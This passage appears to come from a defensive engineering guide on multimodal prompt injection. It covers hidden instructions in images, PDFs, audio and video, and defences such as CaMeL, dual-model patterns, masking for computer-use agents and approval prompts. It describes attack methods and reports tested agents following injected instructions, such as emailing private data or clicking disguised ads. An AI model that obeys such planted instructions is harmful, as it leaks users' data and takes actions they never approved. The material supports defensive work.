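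The relevance column is an inference, because the tests Nasr and colleagues describe used text. OCR could disrupt an attack that depends on an exact string of odd characters, since one misread character might break it. But many of the successful attacks were plain sentences, which OCR would read without trouble. One claimed that a new company policy required deleting a file whenever someone moved a calendar appointment.

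In the detector tests, the attacker's program received the detector's verdict and confidence score after each attempt. A stranger who emails an invoice usually gets neither. The application should restrict what senders can learn about the detector by returning the same short message for every rejected file and limiting how many files one sender can submit.

### Is a detector still worth having?

Nasr and colleagues call detectors a "useful—but limited" component. Detectors are easy to add, can stop unsophisticated attacks, and alert a developer to attempted attacks. But combining several detectors didn't stop the adaptive attacks, and the detectors produced more false alarms than the other defences.

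Suppose an application receives 100 hostile images. Attackers copied 90 of them from published examples and wrote the other 10 specifically for this application. If the detector stops 95% of the copies and 5% of the specially written images, it blocks 86 in total. About two thirds of the 14 that get through are specially written, and these are likely to do the most damage. The developer's log would show only the 86 blocked attacks.

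That log is harmless if the application still requires a purchase order and a person's approval before it pays, but dangerous if the developer takes it as proof that the detector works and removes the approval step. An OCR check is worth its small overhead in an application that keeps its other controls, provided that real invoices don't set it off too often. For a system that can pay invoices by itself, the typed form and the purchase order should come first, because they still limit the attacker when the detector misses an attack.

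## How can an application limit the harm when a manipulated input gets through?

Every check described so far can miss a manipulated image, and the model may then follow any instructions it contains. The last defence is to limit what the model's output can trigger, so that even an attacker who fully controls the model's answers can't send an email or move money. Ordinary code enforces these limits, so they work whether or not anyone recognises the attack.

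### Reading an instruction and acting on it

A model can read a hidden instruction without obeying it. Zhao and colleagues measured the two separately in their test of web-browsing agents. Each agent navigated a page with harmless controls, controls that served the attacker, and one image with an instruction hidden in its texture:

| | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the instruction, with comparison images | 37.33% | 12.67% |
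| Reported the instruction, with attack images | 67.67% | 30.33% |
| Took an action that served the attacker, with comparison images | 2.33% | 1.67% |
| Took an action that served the attacker, with attack images | 4.00% | 3.67% |

The attack images clearly made the instructions easier to read, but their effect on behaviour is uncertain. With 300 images, the last row amounts to 12 and 11 runs for the attack images and 7 and 5 for the comparison images, and chance could explain those differences. When Gemini reported an instruction from an attack image, it also acted for the attacker about 6% of the time, compared with about 12% for GPT-4o.

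These rates don't justify giving an agent more access. Zhao and colleagues optimised their images to be readable, not to persuade an agent. Chen and colleagues, who optimised instructions to trigger a particular tool call, succeeded far more often against undefended models. Even at a 4% rate, an attacker who posts one image where many agents will see it would cause about 40 harmful actions per 1,000 visits.

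According to Zhao and colleagues, an agent's final action depends on what it perceives, its policy, its tool permissions and the state of the page. Of these, a developer who uses a provider's model controls the permissions most directly.

### Give each component only what it needs

Under the principle of least privilege, a model gets only the permissions its task requires. An assistant that turns posters into calendar entries needs to create events, but it doesn't need to read old appointments, invite guests or send email. In the Gemini CLI case, the model could access both the calendar and an email service without approval, and removing either permission would have stopped the theft.

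*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving an agent no more access than its user has, and less where possible. It also recommends replacing general tools with narrow ones. The "find" command, for instance, can run code on the files it finds, so an agent that only has to search should get a tool that can only search.

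Narrow permissions are not enough if a task requires a powerful tool. An assistant that answers email has to be able to send it, so the developer also needs to control how untrusted text can influence the email tool.

### Six ways to keep reading and acting apart

The six patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe follow the same principle. Once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects. Applied to images, the patterns work as follows:

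| Pattern | What the model that reads the image may output | Who may call tools | What an attacker can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | One entry from a fixed list | Code that runs the chosen entry | Which entry runs |
| Plan then execute | Content for the gaps in a fixed plan | The agent, but only for calls in the plan | That content, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A short, checked answer about one file | The step that combines the answers | The answer about the attacker's own file |
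| Dual model | A value that goes into a named variable | A planning model that never sees the value | The value |
| Code then execute | A value, wherever the program asks for one | A program that a model wrote before anyone read the image | The values in the program |
| Context minimisation | A narrow request, such as a database query | Code that runs the request | The request, but not the wording of the final answer |

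An action selector lets the model choose only from a fixed list of actions. A customer service assistant, for example, might only be able to link to an order, open the password settings or open the payment settings. The model doesn't receive the result of the action, so text in the result can't influence it. Trail of Bits named this pattern as a mitigation in the abstract for its Black Hat talk. In the strictest version, the model receives only the user's typed request. If the image can also influence the choice, every action on the list has to be harmless when the model picks it by mistake.

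In the plan-then-execute pattern, the agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. For the request "send today's schedule to my boss", it plans to read the calendar and then email the boss's address. A hidden instruction in a calendar entry can change the text of the email, but it can't change the recipient or add another call. The protection depends on which tools are in the plan. An agent that commits to searching for files and moving them could still move private files to a public folder if an injection determines which files it moves.

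Map-reduce suits large batches. To find the invoices in a folder of 200 scans, the application makes a separate model call for each scan and accepts only a yes or no answer. A manipulated scan can cause the model to classify it wrongly as an invoice, but it can't affect the classification of the other 199. The invoice form in the previous section applies the same idea with more fields.

Simon Willison proposed the dual model pattern in 2023. A privileged model plans the task and can use tools, while a quarantined model reads the untrusted material without access to any tools. If the quarantined model finds an email address, ordinary software stores it in a variable. The privileged model can write "send the reply to $VAR", and the software inserts the address only when it makes the call. The privileged model never reads the address, so an instruction hidden in the address can't change the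 plan.

Code-then-execute goes further by having the privileged model write a complete program, with loops and conditions, before any model reads the untrusted material.

Context minimisation removes material from the conversation once the application has used it. Suppose a customer uploads a photo of a sofa and asks for the price. A model turns the photo into a product search, and the application deletes the photo before a model writes the reply. Text in the photo can still lead to the wrong sofa, but an instruction there to promise a 90% discount won't reach the model writing the reply.

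Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that any single pattern is enough for every threat and recommend combining them.

### A calendar entry from a poster

Suppose a user photographs a poster for "Harbour Jazz Night, Saturday 14 November 2026, 19:30, Old Customs House" and asks an assistant to add it to the calendar. Someone has added two lines in very pale print at the bottom of the poster. One tells the assistant to email the user's appointments to an outside address. The other says the concert has moved to Saturday 21 November.

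An agent that reads the photo and holds all the tools might obey both lines. The developer can instead combine the code-then-execute and dual model patterns. The planning model sees only the user's typed request and writes this program:

```
event = read_poster(photo, fields = [title, date, start, place])
check(event)
create_event(event, guests = none, visibility = private)
```

Ordinary software then runs it:

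1. It sends the photo to a reading model that has no tools and no access to the calendar.
2. The reading model returns the four fields.
3. The software checks that the date is real and in the future, that the time is valid, and that the title and place are short and contain no links.
4. It creates a private event without guests.

The line about the appointments can't make the program send an email, because the program contains no email step and the reading model can't add one. If the reading model copied the instruction into the title, the software would save it as text. The reading model also never received the appointments, so it couldn't reveal them.

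The false date gets through, and the user arrives a week late, because the program only requires a valid date and 21 November is one. Comparing the date with the printed weekday wouldn't help, because 21 November is also a Saturday.

The title is also a risk because text in a calendar entry can start an attack, as Miggo's researchers showed. If the saved title contains an instruction, another assistant may later read and follow it. A length limit reduces the danger, but the application also needs to record that the title came from a photo.

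### How CaMeL tracks where a value came from

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, adds that kind of memory to the code-then-execute pattern. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, describes two layers of protection. Splitting the work between two models protects the sequence of actions, and labels called capabilities control where data may go. A task runs like this:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a program in a Python-like language.
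2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. When a line needs information from untrusted material, the interpreter asks the quarantined model.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source, and a value made from several others carries all their labels.
5. Before every tool call, the interpreter compares the labels on the arguments with the developer's rules, and it blocks the call if they conflict.

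The labels address a weakness in the plain dual model pattern. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes an agent whose plan is to have the quarantined model draft a reply and then send it. If an injection makes that model quote private notes in the draft, the notes leak even though the agent makes only the calls in its plan. In CaMeL the interpreter sets the labels, so hidden text can't get them removed by manipulating a model.

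Suppose the user with the poster also asks the assistant to check for clashes and email the details to a friend, Ana. The developer has written two rules. Recipients must come from the user's request or contacts, and appointments must not leave the account.

| Value | Source | Can it be a recipient? | Can it appear in the email? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's address | The user's contacts | Yes | Yes |
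| Date and place of the concert | The photo | No | Yes |
| Email address printed on the poster | The photo | No | Yes |
| The user's other appointments | The calendar | No | No |

If the reading model now puts the appointments into the email, the interpreter finds the calendar label and blocks the email. However, the rules allow details from the photo, so Ana also gets the false date. A label records only where a value came from, so the interpreter cannot use it to check whether the value is true.

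Someone also has to write rules for each tool. Rules that are too strict block ordinary work, and rules that are too loose let private data out. The design works poorly for requests such as "do what this letter asks", because the privileged model can't plan actions that only the letter describes.

### Agents that work from screenshots

CaMeL suits applications with clearly named tools. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes it as effective on AgentDojo, a simulated test environment for agents. AgentDojo's applications store their data as structured objects and offer a fixed set of tools, so CaMeL's plans averaged only 52 lines of code and about five tool calls.

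A computer-use agent has no such tools. It looks at a screenshot, clicks or types, and then looks at the next screenshot, so every step depends on an image that may include an advertisement or a stranger's message. A rule can forbid sending email, but it can't separate safe clicks from harmful ones by position alone, because the same click could open a menu or delete a file.

#### Planning without seeing the screen

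Foerster and colleagues kept the strict separation. Their planning model writes the whole program before it sees the screen, with branches meant to cover everything that might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. During the task, a quarantined model reports what is on the screen and locates the buttons. It can determine which prepared branch the program takes, but it can't write a new one. The plans averaged 213 lines, 41 tool calls and almost 40 branches, and about half the steps were fallbacks that a given run never used.

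Foerster and colleagues report that the design keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. They tested the protected agent on 109 tasks, apparently the ones that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without protection. It solved 62 of them when given five attempts at each, but only 31, or 28%, when given one. A user whose agent sends emails or edits files can't usually let it try five times and keep the best result.

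The design is also vulnerable to what Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. An attacker who can't add a step can still trick the quarantined model into choosing a harmful branch. In their demonstration, an advertisement looks like a cookie notice. The program contains a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicks the advertisement and lands on the attacker's website.

The researchers tried two defences. The first compared the screenshot with the page's underlying code. This stopped the attack when the advertisement was a simple image, but not when it was interactive, because the attacker could write its code to resemble a cookie notice. The second used another model to confirm what the first model had identified. This model did not reliably distinguish false notices from real ones, and tiny pixel changes in an advertisement defeated it even when the researchers made it sensitive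 enough to raise many false alarms.

#### Showing the planner only the trusted parts

Three later systems use software to cover the untrusted parts of a screenshot before giving it to the planning model. The model can then react to the page without reading what strangers have written on it.

Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, cover reviews, comments and advertisements with labelled boxes. The agent can query a quarantined model about the content under a box, but the answer must be a yes or no, a number, a date or an item from a list. In one extension, the agent can also receive free text if the user approves it. On ten websites built for the test, three models completed about as many tasks as they did without protection, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. None of the attacks in a separate test succeeded.

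The main version relies on honest website owners to mark the untrusted parts of their pages. Nikolić and colleagues also had a model infer the marks from the page structure, and report high agreement with human labels on three sites. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, tested this automatic marking and got a much worse result, with 37% or 44% of the untrusted free text left visible, depending on the model. Their definition of untrusted content is broader, which may explain part of the difference.

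SA-CUA, the paper's own system, starts with the whole screen covered except for the interfaces of the browser and other programs. It uncovers content only when its rules classify that content as something an outsider can't change. The rules rely on the accessibility tree, a description of the screen's elements that screen readers also use. In the same test, SA-CUA left no untrusted free text visible, but it also covered 56% or 77% of the trusted elements on web pages.

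Seip and colleagues point out that even a single yes or no can send an agent down the wrong path. SA-CUA therefore checks a value before the agent acts on it. A component that hasn't seen the value uses a trusted source to work out what it should be. Ordinary code then compares the two, so an attacker can't sway the comparison with persuasive text. For the poster, the component could look up the concert on the venue's website, if the user trusts that site, and find 14 November. The false date would then fail the comparison.

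Seip and colleagues ran 185 tasks with hidden instructions or false values. In 78 of them, the attacker replaced a correct value with a false one of the same type. With the open model Qwen3.8-27B, the attack succeeded against the unprotected agent in at least one of three runs on 44% of these 78 tasks. It never succeeded against SA-CUA, which completed 51% of the 78 tasks, compared with 53% for the unprotected agent.

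The loss was larger on ordinary tasks. SA-CUA completed 31% or 39% of a small OSWorld sample, depending on the planning model, compared with 58% without protection. On a set of web tasks, it completed about 50% instead of 91%. It also used 4.2 times as many tokens, even with caching. It protects only against outside manipulation, so the agent could still publish private information by mistake.

*Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) has the planning model write a small program for each step instead of one for the whole task. Suppose a shop owner asks the agent to copy a customer's review into a product's description field. The program fixes the action (typing) and the target (the description field) before any model reads the review, so the review can supply only the text. If the review contains the instruction "paste this into the title field", the agent types those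 words into the description field.

An attacker could also try to mislead the model that finds the field on the screen, for example with an advertisement that makes it click on the title. Secure-CUA gives this model the covered screenshot too.

Choudhary and colleagues ran 400 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites, five times each with three frontier models. Secure-CUA completed 53.6%, compared with 55.1% for the unprotected agent and 13.2% for the system by Foerster and colleagues. None of these runs included an attack, so the security argument rests on a proof, which assumes that the software has correctly divided the page into trusted and untrusted parts.

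Secure-CUA probably loses less than SA-CUA because it lets the agent type untrusted text without checking whether the text is true. The two teams also used different tasks, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. In both systems, the developer chooses between tasks that fail and false values that get through.

All three systems depend on information about the page's structure, and a photo has none. Nothing in the poster's pixels reliably separates the organiser's text from the attacker's, so the application has to treat the whole photo as untrusted.

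#### Are the newest models safe without this?

Seip and colleagues also gave ten of their hardest attacks to Claude models with Anthropic's default protections. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten and completed every task. Two attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, which both times sent a sales report to an address that resembled a colleague's. Ten attacks are too few to establish safety, because a model vulnerable to a quarter of such attacks would still have about a 6% chance of resisting all ten.

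### When should the application ask the user?

Trail of Bits recommends a confirmation step. The user of the poster assistant has seen the poster and may know the real date, so this step can catch an error that the program can't. How well it works depends on what the confirmation prompt shows and how often it appears.

#### What the prompt has to show

"Allow calendar access?" tells the user nothing about the date. A useful prompt for the poster would contain:

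- the effect of the action, such as "Adds a private event. Nobody gets an invitation."
- the exact title, date, time and place that the calendar will receive
- the part of the canonical input that the date came from, next to the same part of the original
- a warning that the poster contains two different dates

Ordinary code should build the prompt that reviewers see directly from the tool call. If a model summarizes the call instead, an injection can make a harmful call sound harmless. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Google DeepMind expects attacks that show reviewers such misleading summaries.

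After the user agrees, the application has to run exactly the call it displayed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research in which the executed action differed from the approved one. The approval prompt should also reveal or remove invisible characters. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a prompt-injected assistant could use them to hide private data in an email that looks normal even to a careful user.

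Sometimes a call alone doesn't give the user enough information to decide whether to approve it. "Share the folder Concert with Ana" looks fine unless the user knows that the agent has just copied tax records into that folder. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* identifies this as a new problem with approving agents' actions. The approval prompt for a sensitive call should therefore include the earlier steps that affected the data.

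Technical prompts often fail in a similar way. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and 31 involved prompts that didn't give users enough information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run.

#### Why more prompts can make an agent less safe

The same analysis found 80 reports in which users had automatically approved every action. Some did so to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. The study can't show how common this is among all users, because it drew on reports of problems. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* says that Anthropic and Perplexity, which both offer agents, also identify approval fatigue as a core weakness.

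*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking a person to approve more actions can make a system less safe. It bases this on a model of how reviewers tire, not on a study of people. As a made-up example, suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day and one is hostile. One application asks about only the five actions it rates riskiest. These include the hostile one 80% of the time, and an attentive reviewer recognises it in 90% of those cases, so the application stops 72% of attacks. Another application asks about all 500, and its tired reviewer catches the hostile one only 20% of the time.

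Even attentive users may miss an attack. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites a study in which people rarely noticed when someone used a compromised agent to deceive them. Replacing the user with an automatic reviewer doesn't remove the problem. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test in which automated permission systems missed some actions that went beyond what an ambiguous request allowed.

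#### Which actions need a prompt

The developer can save the user's attention for actions that are hard to undo or that affect other people:

| Action | What the application does |
|---|---|
| Answer a question about the photo | Answers without a prompt |
| Create a private calendar entry | Creates it, then shows the date with its source and an undo button |
| Invite guests or send an email | Asks first, showing the recipients and the full text |
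| Pay an invoice | Checks it against company records, then asks |
| Delete files or change permissions | Doesn't offer the tool for tasks that involve untrusted images |

Emails to colleagues still warrant a confirmation prompt. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that sends email within the company without asking the user. Restricting it to internal recipients would keep data from leaving the company, but an attacker could still have the assistant ask a colleague to approve something or ignore an alert.

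Amazon's Bedrock Agents, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, has one mode in which the user confirms an action and another in which the user can edit its details first. The second mode would suit the poster, because a user who spots the wrong date could correct it instead of rejecting the entry. An email is fairly easy to review on a desktop screen but much harder to check when a smartwatch reads it aloud, so an application might hold actions that need review until the user is at a screen.

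Separating reading from acting also means the user sees fewer prompts. The poster program can't send email, so the application never has to ask about it, and the user can concentrate on the date.

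## Do the same defences work for documents, audio and video?

Limits on tool calls work for any kind of input, but checks on the input itself have to change with the format, because each format gives the user and the model different ways to end up with different content:

| Format | What the user sees or hears | What the model may receive | Canonical input |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF | The page as drawn on the screen | Stored text that the page doesn't show | Page images, or text read from them |
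| Audio | The full recording, often in stereo | One channel with fewer samples per second | A filtered single-channel file |
| Video | About 30 frames per second | A small selection of frames | The selected frames and their times |

### Documents with two versions of the text

A PDF contains instructions for drawing each character, line and picture on a page. Software can follow those instructions to produce the page a person sees, or it can skip the drawing and extract the characters, known as the text layer.

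On an honest invoice, the visible page and the text layer both give a total of €90.00. But the text layer can also contain a sentence hidden from the reader because it is white on white, in tiny type, behind a picture or beyond the edge of the page. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) lists these methods and several others, including fonts that draw a different character from the one stored. With such a font, the page could show €90.00 while the text layer contains 900.00.

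Anthropic extracts the text of each PDF page and gives it to the model with an image of the page. OpenAI's *File inputs* describes the same procedure for models with vision. Google's *Document understanding* describes "native vision" that goes beyond text extraction, which suggests that Gemini may use the text too. A user who checks every page may therefore see only part of the input.

Developers have little control over this conversion. Anthropic's resize-error setting doesn't cover PDF pages. OpenAI's "detail" setting for PDFs changes only the page images, not the extracted text. Its default, "auto", means high detail for GPT-5.6 and later models and low detail for earlier ones. Google Cloud's *Document understanding* gives a default resolution of 560 tokens for one Gemini model, with OCR for scanned PDFs switched off.

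Other documents can lose more content. OpenAI and Google reduce Word files to text, so charts disappear. For spreadsheets, OpenAI reads at most the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds a model-generated summary. If an expense report has 1,200 rows on one sheet, the last 200 never reach the model, and the user can't tell this from their own copy.

An intermediary can also change what the model receives. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, uses a separate OCR engine by default when the chosen model can't process PDFs itself. When OCR extracts pictures from a PDF, OpenRouter forwards at most eight of them, along with all the text.

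### Rendering the pages in the application

The application can avoid the provider's conversion by preparing the document itself:

1. It renders every page as a PNG, with one fixed library and at a size that fits the model's limits.
2. It runs OCR on these images.
3. It extracts the text layer and compares it with the OCR result, one small area at a time.
4. It holds the document for review if the text layer contains words that the page doesn't show.
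5. It sends either the page images or the OCR text, but never the original PDF.

An A4 page fits within Claude's standard tier at about 112 dots per inch and within the high-resolution tier at about 196. At 112, 6-point type is about 9 pixels high, roughly where most models in Cisco's tests began to read reliably. At 196, it is about 16 pixels high. Because these pages are now ordinary images, the developer can use Anthropic's resize-error setting for them, even when they are nested inside a document's content. Anthropic sets a stricter size limit when a request contains many images, so a long document may need several requests.

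If the application sends only what it rendered, text that is invisible on the page can't reach the model, even when the comparison misses it. The comparison is still useful because it reveals that someone tried to hide text.

#### How well does the comparison work?

Murray's program looks for phrases similar to ten suspicious ones, such as "give a positive review". When it finds a match, it renders that part of the page as an image, runs OCR on it and checks for words that are in the text layer but not in the image. It found the hidden instructions in all 113 real documents that contained them, mostly CVs and academic papers. In 3,257 conference papers, it raised three false alarms (0.09%), all caused by OCR errors.

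The perfect detection score is less impressive than it sounds, because Murray found many of the 113 documents by searching the web for phrases much like those on the list. A hidden line such as "Use the new bank account" might not resemble any phrase on the list. The conference's organisers had reported hidden prompts in accepted papers, but the program found none in the published versions, either because the authors had removed them or because the program missed them.

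An application could skip the phrase search and compare every block of text. That would cover any wording but create many more chances for OCR errors to cause false alarms. It would also take longer than the selective version, which already averaged 68 seconds per paper on a laptop.

*CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) tested a detector that uses both the words and how the PDF places and draws them. The detector missed only 2 of 973 PDFs with hidden instructions, but it flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless ones. At that 4% rate, an application that receives 10,000 harmless documents a day would have to review about 400. PromptGuard, the text classifier that Nasr and colleagues also attacked, found only 25% of the hidden instructions. It received only the extracted text, which doesn't show whether a sentence was white or off the page.

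All the harmless documents were one-page PDFs generated by a program from 14 templates, and nobody adapted the attacks to the detector. The researchers also tested hiding methods left out of the training data. For acrostics, which spread an instruction across the letters of a longer text, the detector rated the manipulated file as more suspicious than its harmless counterpart only 42% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

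#### Page images or text?

Security is one reason to send the images. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) turned untrusted text into plain black-on-white images and found that most of the ten models they tested became less likely to obey instructions in the text. This agrees with the earlier finding that Qwen followed commands in transcripts more often than commands in page images.

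They also let attackers adapt, using two automated methods and seven experts who spent 144 hours on the task. The table gives the percentage of test cases in which at least one of the resulting attacks worked:

| Model | Untrusted text sent as text | Sent as an image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3 | 31.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8 | 40.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3 | 11.9 |
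| GPT-5.5 | 19.0 | 16.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0 | 97.8 |

The benefit was large for Claude Haiku 4.5 and close to zero for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The percentages for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are consistent with a set of 42 cases, so each of those drops probably comes from a single case.

Images also cause reading errors. On a set of programming tasks, where one wrong character can ruin an edit, the success rates of two of three models were 9 or 10 percentage points lower with images. On customer service tasks, the drop was about 2 points at most. For an invoice, the application can limit this risk by using ordinary code to compare the model's amounts and reference numbers with the OCR result.

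The protection may not last. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to training on typed instructions. When they trained three open models on harmless instructions in images, the success rate of attacks through images rose by 13 to 19 percentage points. A provider training a model to use screens better could weaken the defence in the same way. Scanned PDFs don't benefit from the defence because their visible text is already an image.

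### Audio that changes when software resamples it

A digital recording consists of measurements of a sound wave taken at regular intervals, and the sampling rate is the number of measurements per second. Phones often record at 48,000 measurements per second (48 kHz), while many speech models work at 16 kHz. A recording can represent only tones below half its sampling rate, known as the Nyquist limit, which is 8 kHz for 16 kHz audio.

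Suppose a 48 kHz recording contains a tone of 15 kHz, and software converts it to 16 kHz by keeping every third sample. Sample number n then has the value

cos(2π · 15,000n / 16,000) = cos(2πn − 2π · 1,000n / 16,000) = cos(2π · 1,000n / 16,000)

The term 2πn drops out because it represents whole turns, and the cosine is the same for positive and negative angles. The result is identical to that of a 1 kHz tone. Many adults can barely hear 15 kHz, but 1 kHz is in the middle of the range of speech. This is the same aliasing that produces hidden pictures.

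An anti-aliasing filter prevents aliasing by removing everything above 8 kHz before the software discards samples. The application should apply this filter itself and save the result without lossy compression.

It should also mix the channels. The usual method is to average left and right:

mono = (left + right) / 2

If a voice has a value of 0.4 on the left and −0.4 on the right, averaging the channels gives 0, so the model's input doesn't contain the voice that a person with headphones hears. A quieter sound that is identical in both channels is unchanged by averaging and may be all that remains. A server that keeps only the left channel causes a different mismatch. With a single-channel canonical file, the result no longer depends on the server's method, and the user can play the file to hear what the application sends.

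Anthropic's resize-error setting applies only to images, so for audio the developer's main control is over the file they send. If the provider doesn't publish its sampling rate or filter, the developer can send a 48 kHz file containing only a 15 kHz tone and ask the model to describe it. Resampling to 16 kHz should leave silence if the server uses a good filter, or a 1 kHz tone if it uses none. The developer also needs to send real silence and a real 1 kHz tone for comparison, because the model may be poor at describing either.

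#### Attacks that a good resampler leaves in place

Resampling can weaken attacks that don't depend on aliasing. In a small test, *ALIF* (2024) downsampled manipulated voice commands to 12 kHz, and 38.64% still worked on the speech platforms of the time. An attacker who knew the new rate could probably do better.

The filter doesn't stop other attacks because it acts too late or on the wrong frequencies. *Sirens' Whisper* (2026) describes commands sent as near-ultrasound, which distortion in the microphone turns into ordinary speech before the application receives the recording. A user who plays the recording back should hear that speech. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) describes instructions hidden in small changes to a sound, much like the tiny pixel changes in images. Users are unlikely to notice those changes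 on playback.

Very low tones can also disrupt a model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures*, added a low-frequency signal to recordings and tested six models, including GPT-audio-mini and Gemini-3.5-flash. Listeners rated its audibility at 1.33 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 1.17 for clean audio. In the worst case, a model's accuracy at recognising emotions fell from 75% to 8%. The signal causes errors in interpreting the recording but doesn't give the model instructions. The researchers simulated the signal's effect at the microphone, so its range in a real room is uncertain.

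### Comparing two transcripts

An application can check audio much as ScaleGuard checks images, by transcribing two versions of a recording and looking for words that appear in only one. Many speech recognisers resample audio themselves, so they may convert the original and a filtered copy to the same data. To test for aliasing, the application should therefore make both 16 kHz versions itself, one with a filter and one without. A sentence that appears only in the transcript of the unfiltered version is a strong warning sign.

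Small differences between transcripts are normal. If each transcript gets 5% of the words wrong, two transcripts of a 100-word message can disagree in up to ten places without any attack. The application could ignore isolated differences and react only to several new words in a row, but it should compare amounts and account numbers exactly.

Apparently no one has published a test of this comparison against aliasing on a current speech model. The closest result comes from *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures*, which compares two recordings instead of two transcripts. When a detector finds unusual low frequencies, the application asks the user to repeat the message. The model then receives both recordings and is told to use only what is consistent and intelligible in both. This raised average accuracy under attack from 28.5% to 46.1%. But the second recording was clean, so an attacker who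 keeps the signal running could reduce the benefit. The method also can't help with an uploaded file that nobody can record again.

As with images, a transcript can be riskier than the original audio. In *Render Before Reading*, hostile instructions succeeded 27.3% of the time when GPT-Audio-Mini received them as text, but 1.3% when it received them as speech. With Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, the rate fell from 50.5% to 15.8%. The researchers tested only these two models and call the result a proof of concept.

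### Video frames that the model never receives

Most video models read only a selection of frames. A model that samples one frame per second from a 30-frame-per-second video receives 1 frame in 30, so the other 29 can show anything without the model receiving it. An equally serious problem arises if an attacker knows the sampling schedule and changes only the selected frames. The model then receives only changed frames, while the user sees each one for a thirtieth of a second.

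Cao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, tested whether video models report harmful content that people can easily see. They replaced four seconds of ordinary videos with violent, criminal or pornographic clips, then asked five open models whether each video contained such material. On average, each model missed between 93% and 100% of the clips.

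Gaps between frames explain only part of this. In the researchers' example, a model takes 16 frames from a two-minute video, one every eight seconds, so a four-second clip placed at random has a 50% chance of containing a selected frame. If the models had reported everything they received, they would have missed about half the clips.

In another test, the harmful clip played in a corner of every frame, and the models still missed it 71% to 99% of the time, so choosing better frames can't fully solve the problem. Even when a model gave the right answer, it often couldn't locate the clip, and some of the timestamps it gave were past the end of the video.

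#### Choosing the frames in the application

For video, the application can extract the frames itself, label each with its time and send them as ordinary images. The developer can then use the provider's image controls, such as Anthropic's resize-error setting or OpenAI's detail level. If the application uploads the whole video, the provider chooses the frames, subject to any sampling settings it offers. Extracted frames contain no sound, so the audio track needs its own canonical file.

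A frame of 640 by 360 pixels uses 23 × 13 = 299 tokens on Claude. Sampling a one-minute video at one frame per second gives 60 frames, which use 17,940 tokens, while all 1,800 frames would use 538,200. The user can look through 60 thumbnails on one page before the application sends the frames. An hour of video would produce 3,600 thumbnails, and few people would check them all.

Sampling video frames at random times makes it harder for an attacker to target the frames the model receives. Suppose the application picks one random moment in each second, and an attacker has changed one frame per second at the times the old fixed schedule used. In a one-minute video, the model should receive about 2 changed frames instead of 60. Random times help less with brief content that falls between sampled frames. With one random frame every eight seconds, a four-second clip still has at least a 50% chance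 of being missed, so the application also needs to sample more frames.

Ordinary code can search a video for single-frame flashes without calling a model. If one frame differs sharply from the frames before and after it, and those two look alike, someone may have inserted it. Camera flashes and stage lighting will cause false alarms. Cao and colleagues excluded single-frame flashes from their tests, so their results don't show how well this check would work.

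#### Selecting frames by relevance

Some systems score every candidate frame for how well it matches the user's question and keep the best matches. Cao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models*, found that one such method missed 16.7% of harmful clips, compared with roughly 90% when frames were evenly spaced. They then made small changes to the clips' pixels that lowered the relevance scores to almost zero. People could still recognise the clips, but average miss rates across three selection methods and six open models rose to between 84% and 97%.

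A fixed schedule ignores relevance scores, so an attacker can't influence it this way, but it misses many short clips even without an attack. In one test, re-encoding the video with ordinary compression before selection reduced the attack's success from 94% to 83%, and shrinking the video to 360p reduced it to 46%. Shrinking also removes detail, and an attacker could prepare for it.

Cao and colleagues recommend varying the number of selected frames at random, checking a random sample of the discarded ones, and logging the relevance scores so that developers can later spot a sudden collapse in them. They also suggest running the harmful-content filter on a different kind of model from the one that scores the frames. An application could choose half its frames by relevance and half at random times.

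Neither study tested a closed commercial model, so the miss rates may not apply to current services. A developer can measure the risk by inserting a four-second card showing a number in large type at different points in ordinary videos and asking the model to read the number. Repeating the test with frames that the application selects itself would show how many misses come from the provider's sampling.
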